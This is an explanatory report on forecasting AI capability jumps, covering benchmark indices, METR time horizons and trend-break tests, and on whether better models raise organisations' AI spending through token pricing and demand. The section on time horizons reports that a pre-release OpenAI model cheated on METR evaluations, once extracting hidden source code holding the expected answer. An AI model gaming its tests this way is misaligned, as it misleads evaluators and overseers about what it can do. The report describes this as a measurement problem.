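# Forecasting major AI capability jumps, and whether they lead organisations to spend more on AI

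## Capability jumps, model releases and how organisations pay for AI

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and other data, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. They release new models every few months. Most are somewhat better than the ones before, and a few are much better. Researchers and professional forecasters try to predict when the much better ones will come. Investors and the managers who set budgets also want to know whether such a model will make organisations spend more on AI.

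A jump in AI capability may not raise a company's revenue, because the company can keep a far stronger model to itself or sell it to customers who then stop paying for the older one. People often treat a forecast of capability as a forecast of revenue, but going from one to the other requires an argument.

### Jumps and steady improvement

A frontier model is one at or close to the highest measured capability at a given date. Models hold this status only temporarily. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, led the field for roughly a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of which models firms buy and what they pay, found that the price of a GPT-4-class model then fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

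Researchers measure capability by scoring models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as graduate-level science questions or programming problems with known answers. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so several groups combine many benchmarks into one index.

A capability jump is a gain in measured capability clearly larger than the earlier trend would have predicted by that date. Suppose the best score on an index has been rising by two points a month. A ten-point gain five months after the last leading model sets a record but is not a jump, because it matches the trend. If the same gain came after two months, when the trend predicted four points, it would be a jump.

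Demirer and colleagues traced the top score on one such index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.08 and GPT-4 scored 0.24. Rival companies then made some small gains before OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers, raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had. Later reasoning models each added less. The researchers warn that the index has no fixed economic meaning, since a rise from 20 to 21 may be worth more or less to a user than a rise from 60 to 61.

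A model can be its developer's most capable yet without being a jump above the trend, as Anthropic's own assessments of two 2026 models show. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model in April, describes a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases had brought, with gains above the previous trend. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, calls it the most capable model the company had ever trained but places its ability at AI research on the expected trendline.

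### When a laboratory has a capability, when it sells it, and when anyone uses it

Three dates matter for both questions: when a laboratory achieves a capability, when it releases the model, and when organisations start using the model. These dates can be months or years apart.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of it on 7 April but could not buy it. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software. Claude Fable 5, a model of at least similar general ability, went on general sale on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

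AI companies can have a model for months before they release it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company worked on GPT-4's safety and assessed its risks for six months before the release. The study also covers what researchers expected laboratories to do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a laboratory would hold back its strongest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. According to an updated version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before their public release. Forecasters therefore have to state whether they are predicting when a laboratory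 will have a capability or when customers will be able to buy it, since the two dates may be months apart.

Comparing spending before and after a release also requires knowing when the model was on sale. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anyone who compared June's spending with May's to find the effect of Fable 5 would be measuring about three days of sales. Commentators have also got the launch date wrong. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, put it in March, when no Fable model was on sale, and the investor Tunguz put it on 24 July. Anyone who used either date for a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the model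 changes that had other causes.

After a model is released, organisations need time to test it, connect it to their software and find the budget. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, three years after ChatGPT launched. Of those firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer.

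Other counts are much higher. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that 78% of US firms use AI, according to their executives. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 more than half of the businesses in the records of Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company, were paying for an AI product. Payment records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. None of the three figures measures how heavily a firm uses AI, which determines how much it spends.

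### Subscriptions, tokens and coding agents

The simplest way for an organisation to buy AI is by subscription, paying a fixed monthly fee for each employee's access, usually called a seat. It can instead pay by the token, the unit of text that companies use to meter AI use. According to O'Brien (2026) in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, a token is about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Metered customers usually connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the seller bills them for the tokens that software sends and receives.

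Coding agents are a third kind of purchase. These programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, use a model to read, write, run and repair software over many steps. At each step the agent sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and a record of the work so far, so one request from a programmer can use far more tokens than a question in a chat window. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* counts subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs as separate kinds of business spending. The median firm in the paper spends $11.38 per employee per month, about the price of one seat, while the top 1% of firms spend about $7,450.

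Sellers charge less for input tokens (the text a customer sends) than for output tokens (the text the model writes), because the model reads a prompt in a single pass but generates its answer step by step. Demirer and colleagues found that output tokens cost a median of three times as much as input tokens. Customers also pay for the tokens that reasoning models produce while working towards an answer.

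Discounts can bring a customer's bill far below the list price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 100,000 input tokens, perhaps a long contract with instructions, and 4,000 output tokens costs 60 cents. If 90,000 of the input tokens are already in the cache, a store of text the model has recently processed, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for them, and the cost drops to about 20 cents. A customer who can wait may also send the request as part of a batch at half price. The discounts stack, so the request then costs just under 10 cents. The average price across all 104,000 tokens falls from $5.77 to 94 cents per million, with no change to the list prices.

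The useful figure is therefore the effective price, which is the average customers pay per million tokens after discounts and across the models they choose. It falls when sellers cut prices, and also when customers use the cache better or move to a cheaper model.

Subscriptions and metering overlap, because most subscriptions come with usage limits. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on several plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and after that had to buy credits. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes other mixtures, including a prepaid wallet, a promise to spend a minimum amount in return for cheaper tokens, and a flat fee plus a charge per token. A firm whose subscription has a usage limit pays nothing extra until it reaches the limit, and then pays for each additional token.

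### Price times volume

For metered use, spending is the effective price multiplied by the number of tokens bought. A price cut therefore lowers the bill unless use grows enough to offset it, which takes a larger percentage increase than the percentage cut in price. In Ramp's data, as Roytburg reports, the effective price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. A business would have had to buy 69% more tokens in September to spend as much as in March. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, so use must rise to five times its earlier level for OpenAI to take in as much from the model as before.

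Economists describe the response with the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price. It is normally negative, since people buy more when prices fall, but economists often drop the sign. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. The table shows what happens when the price halves, assuming the elasticity stays constant as the price falls.

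| Price elasticity | Change in tokens bought | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.11 | +116% | +8% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

The 1.11 estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared daily use of the same open-source model at sellers charging different prices. It is probably too high for AI as a whole, because buyers switch between sellers of an identical product much more easily than between using AI and not using it. The researchers therefore doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run, but they allow that the response could be larger over years, as firms decide whether to use AI at all.

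Elasticity measures how much more customers buy when the same product gets cheaper, so it is of limited use for predicting demand for a new model, which is a different product. Customers may buy more of the new model at an unchanged price because it can do things the old one couldn't, or they may buy fewer tokens because it gets the answer right the first time.

Spending here means what organisations pay to use AI. It excludes technology companies' investment in data centres, which Roytburg estimates at roughly 2% of GDP a year. Some of these companies borrow to build data centres before they have any tenants. Their investment reflects what they expect customers to pay in future, and it can keep rising for some time while customers cut back.

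### From a better model to a bigger bill

The claim under test is that when a laboratory releases a better model, the model does more useful work, so organisations use more AI and spend more on it. Any of these steps can fail. A model may improve at competition mathematics without getting better at processing a firm's invoices. It may get better at invoices but only take over work that an older model was already doing (substitution), without adding to total use (market expansion). Or total use may grow while the price falls faster, so spending falls.

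Some people in the industry hold that demand for better models is nearly unlimited. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that an engineer on $500,000 a year ought to be using $250,000 worth of tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. But the two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity, and new kinds of use could explain as much of the doubling as low prices do. The heads of Alphabet and Amazon, quoted by Tunguz, said in mid-2026 that they could not build capacity fast enough to meet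 demand. This is evidence of strong demand at current prices, though it comes from companies that sell the capacity, and it doesn't show whether customers want the best models or just a lot of cheap ones.

The opposing view is that cheaper models are already good enough for most work. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, writes that mid-tier models have 90% of flagship capability at one-sixth of the cost. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that businesses will still pay high prices, but that they compare products and the mid-tier ones "are also really good". Businesses can also wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that in 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. So far, though, only 3.6% of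 the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the level of capability that firms consider good enough stays the same as models improve. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models, by the capability of the model that handled them. In December 2025, the model at the 90th percentile scored about 0.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, which care more about capability than the average firm does, so other firms probably use models that are further behind the best. However, the median score on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the same year, as customers moved to more capable models that were still behind the best available. If other firms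 behave the same way, a capability jump could raise spending after a delay, even though few of them ever pay for the newest model.

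## Measuring capability and detecting a jump

To say that a model beat the trend, a forecaster needs a scale that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark can be too hard for old models and too easy for new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

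### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues join the benchmarks together with a statistical model. It has one number for each AI model, its capability, and two for each benchmark: a difficulty, and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

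A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When its capability is well above or below that difficulty, gains in capability hardly change the score.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have a score on every benchmark, but the benchmarks can be compared through the models they share. If several models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, which helps to estimate the capability of a model that has a score on only one of the two. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

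Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. If every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, the predicted scores would stay the same, so someone has to pick reference points. On the scale in the 2025 paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 of their units a year, or roughly 13 ECI points.

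The same progress can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. Suppose a model gains 0.55 units and every benchmark has a slope of 2. The exponent in the formula then changes by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 on every benchmark, but the effect on the score depends on where the model started on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Much too hard for the model | 5% | 14% |
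| Matched to the model | 50% | 75% |
| Easy for the model | 95% | 98% |

An observer would report a jump if they followed only the matched benchmark, and stalled progress if they followed only the easy one.

Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how quickly a model's expected score rises with its capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles). When a model moves from 140 to 150 on the ECI, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A steep benchmark separates similar models well but covers a narrow range of capability.

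A benchmark is most informative about models that score near the middle of its range. In a simplified version of the index in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The newest models are the most likely to score near the top, so uncertainty tends to be largest for the models that forecasters most want to measure precisely.

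A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166. For a firm buying AI to write software, the leader would have been Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 to Astra's 164 on a version of the index built only from software benchmarks.

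### Time horizons

The time horizon measures an AI model's capability in hours of human work rather than abstract points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the calculation. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection of software and research problems, then run the model on the tasks and record which ones it completes. They fit a logistic curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

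Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, and its odds of success fall by a factor of 2.7 each time the task doubles in length. It will complete about 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about an hour and a half. Task lengths are measured by how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

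The curve is reliable only if the collection includes enough tasks on both sides of the 50% point. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or about two years of progress at the 2019–2025 pace. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. Cotra, who also works at METR, adds that researchers had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. METR treats any result above 16 hours on that collection of tasks as unreliable.

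When few tasks are left to separate the best models, small choices in the analysis start to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed shortens its time horizon by about 25%. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

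Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added much longer tasks, and that the best models could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

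### Finding a change of pace

The best models' ECI scores rise in a nearly straight line, and so do their time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. If progress speeds up, the line bends upward. The simplest test is to try each possible date for the bend, fit one slope before it and another after it, and keep the date that leaves the smallest errors. Two slopes always fit past data at least as well as one, even when nothing has changed, so a fair test has to penalise the extra flexibility or check the fit against later data.

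Epoch AI fitted a breakpoint to the best ECI scores and found that their growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The slope before April 2024 is based on few models, released at uneven intervals. In the accompanying scores, GPT-4 was 7 points above GPT-3.5, which was released a year earlier, while Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4, was less than one point above GPT-4. The exact date of the break deserves little weight because that nearly flat year comes just before it.

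Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. These included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and curves that had a breakpoint or bent upwards at various rates. The most extreme curve reached infinity at a finite date.

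They judged the curves by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. They then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the process to the end of the record. The main comparison used errors over the following six months. They also checked whether the ranking changed when they removed observations, in case it depended on a single release.

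Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictor was the pair of lines, in which reasoning models start at a higher level and improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The test also wasn't entirely blind, because they listed the curves to test in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had done well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes a similar limit for time horizons, where four reasonable curves fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

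WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests the benchmark's rules may explain this, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. Progress on work without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

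When the trend changes, so does the size of the gain that counts as a jump. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated progress at 14 ECI points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models. A gain of seven points in six months would have been more than double the gain expected under the slower trend, but it is normal under the faster one.

Measurement error also limits how well a jump can be detected. The same analysis gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That is about three points either way, or two to three months of progress at the current pace. A model that scores two points above the line may therefore be a jump, or may just have been tested on benchmarks that favoured it. The line is also uncertain, so the real margin of error is wider.

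### The Bayesian index

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI in November 2026. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI wanted better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparison between models. The new method keeps the same logistic formula. The earlier method, described in the 2025 paper, estimated a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope, while the Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values with a probability for each. A model's published ECI is the average of its range.

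The new method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still define the scale, so their positions on it have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch records it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might, because on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula converts a score of 99% to a capability about 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to about 33 points above. A model's other scores should reduce the effect on its final ECI, but less so if many of its scores are perfect.

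Scores also change whenever Epoch adds data, even for models that nobody has tested again. GPT-5 mini scored 144.2 in one of Epoch's published tables and 145.9 in a later one. A week after the change of method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Subtracting an older published score from that figure could mix a real gain with a revision. A forecast that names a target score therefore also needs to name the version of the index.

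### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Detecting a change in the pace of progress requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, whereas ranking models requires only their order. If a point near the top of the scale represents less improvement than one near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

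*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. The logistic curve determines the size of the steps. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the curve makes the distance from 27% to 88% three times the distance from 27% to 50%. Other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well but would space the models differently. According to the essay, the data can show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

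Time horizons are measured in a familiar unit, but the size of a jump still depends on the scale used. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but hardly anyone believes the update was that large an advance. The same increase is 1.3 doublings, and the update raised the ECI score by 5 points, from 150 to 155. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely track the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a steady line on a chart of scores and an explosive curve on a chart of minutes.

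How much the exact spacing of scores matters depends on the claim. The essay checks this by replacing every ECI score with the model's rank. Scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so the broad picture doesn't depend much on the spacing, but a claim that one model is four points above the trend does. Claims of acceleration depend on it partly. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but not into a sharp corner. Epoch's tests could not clearly distinguish a curve from a corner, so the choice of scale could account for some of the acceleration.

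The ECI and the time horizon may also share a more specific flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The statistical model can separate steeper benchmarks from faster progress only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve. Otherwise, some of the change in the tests will show up as a change in the AI models.

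METR's collection similarly joins two kinds of task. About a quarter are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects in which many steps have to go right. Success on a long project is very sensitive to reliability at each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step project 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Progress on METR's collection speeds up at about the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the long ones. If the join between the two kinds of task causes this speed-up, the time horizon does not independently confirm the acceleration in the ECI.

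WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join and shows no acceleration, which is consistent with this account. It is also consistent with Epoch's explanation that WeirdML's rules don't suit reasoning models. Analysts could help to distinguish these explanations by recalculating the index using only benchmarks older than the models they score. For now, it seems more likely that the tests exaggerate a real improvement than that there was none. On a single version of the index, the reasoning model o1 scored 7 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, a non-reasoning model also released in December 2024. A mix of tests that favoured reasoning models would widen that gap, but it would have to favour them very heavily to create all of it.

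### A record from few sources

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked whether public data can support forecasts that give dates. Costa collected records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to relate the computing power used in training to later capability. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. For 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, companies had published too little for anyone to estimate training compute. None of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon.

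Costa also tested the effect of replacing a benchmark with a new version. METR had measured seven models on both versions of its task collection, and a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change of version for faster progress. The confidence interval for the 1.2 figure runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true difference may be negligible or large. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

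The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. Errors in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52 of its results, so those results can't count as 52 separate confirmations.

These proportions partly reflect Costa's focus on time horizons, which means the audit includes a lot of METR data, and Costa describes it as a sample, not a census. The ECI draws on more benchmarks and doesn't require training compute figures, so the gaps in those figures weaken compute-based forecasts more than tests for a bend in the ECI. Version changes and shared sources are problems for both.

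Costa recommends tracking several kinds of measurement side by side instead of seeking one better score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) moves towards this by using separate scales for abilities such as agentic work and fluid intelligence, with human results for comparison. The drawback of splitting the index is that the same limited data must determine more numbers. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution from the rest, which shifts the dates at which models reach the human levels by a few months to years.

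## Forecasts from past trends and from the inputs to progress

Forecasters who work from data mostly use one of two methods. Some extend a measured trend, such as the growth of the time horizon, until it reaches the level they care about. Others forecast the computing power and research that produce better models, and estimate the capability that should follow. Forecasting the inputs is more complicated, but it can allow for a slowdown in investment or for AI speeding up its own development.

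### Extending the trend

When a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A tenfold rise in the time horizon takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 23 months if it doubles every seven.

METR's data support both rates, but for different periods. METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven). More recent models have improved faster. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

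The table shows how long it would take to reach each target if the present time horizon is 40 hours. That figure is based on the working week in Faisal's account of the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Target | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Ten times the present level (400 hours) | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
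| A working year (2,000 hours) | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

The choice of doubling time matters most for distant targets. Models would reach year-long tasks in spring 2028 at the fastest rate and in spring 2030 at the slowest. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true time horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date is one doubling time later. The starting value is uncertain because, in its January collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

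An older measurement gives a rough test of the two rates. METR puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. By November, fifteen months later, it would have reached about 10 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 31 hours if it doubled every four. The November figure of roughly 40 hours is much closer to the four-month projection. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison can't give a precise doubling time, but it suggests that the seven-month rate is now too slow.

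The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has not yet shown any sign of slowing. Until it does, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling, so the data can't be used to estimate a ceiling or to rule one out.

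A forecast date for software tasks doesn't apply directly to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but starting from different levels. If time horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is a tenth as long as software's is about 13 months behind. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a thousandfold difference would mean a delay of more than three years. The people METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the project, so its task lengths reflect how long a new hire or outside contractor would need. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

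### Compute and algorithms

Trend extension works only while the causes of progress keep growing as they have. One cause is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which companies increase by buying more and better chips. Another is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Forecasters often multiply the two to get a single quantity called effective compute. If a company triples its training compute in a year and its methods become 3.5 times as efficient, its effective compute rises about tenfold.

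Early forecasts of this kind based their estimates on the human brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes several attempts to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted AGI by 2010, later revising the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, added a forecast of algorithmic progress, and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson then added the effect of AI doing some of the research, and got 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Forecasts like these depend on estimates of how much compute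 is needed and how soon it will be available, and either estimate can be wrong.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, dropped the brain and used the time horizon. They wanted to know what would happen to its growth if companies stopped expanding their compute so quickly. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then:

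growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and the methods stay the same.

The next step is to explain algorithmic progress. They use a standard economic model of research in which progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and improvements may become harder to find as methods get better. Call the benefit of extra experiments λ and the growing difficulty β. For algorithmic efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, experimental compute has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the long run, that gives:

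growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

If a company divides its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts grow at the same rate. Putting the two equations together then gives:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the multiplier must have been roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β imply a value of about 0.9. If the multiplier stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. A seven-month doubling time would become 14 months, and a tenfold rise would take nearly four years instead of two.

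The researchers tested part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same training methods but use different amounts of compute, which makes it possible to isolate γ. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, and a single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened slightly at the top. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute removed some of this flattening and raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The test covered only two families, and the researchers had inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They don't regard the test as decisive.

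One estimate of the possible delay uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. A model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% one, so more of the progress towards one month would happen after the slowdown begins. More distant milestones would be delayed longer for the same reason.

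Accounting for human researchers changes the result only a little. If staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The more important assumption is that AI never becomes a large enough part of the research workforce to speed up progress without more compute. The authors say their forecast holds only until that happens.

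The time horizon began to grow faster in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that compute costs had not sped up to match. Growth in the time horizon therefore isn't always proportional to growth in compute. The essay attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies had been using so little compute for it that they could expand it very quickly without expanding the total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does, so the essay forecast a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

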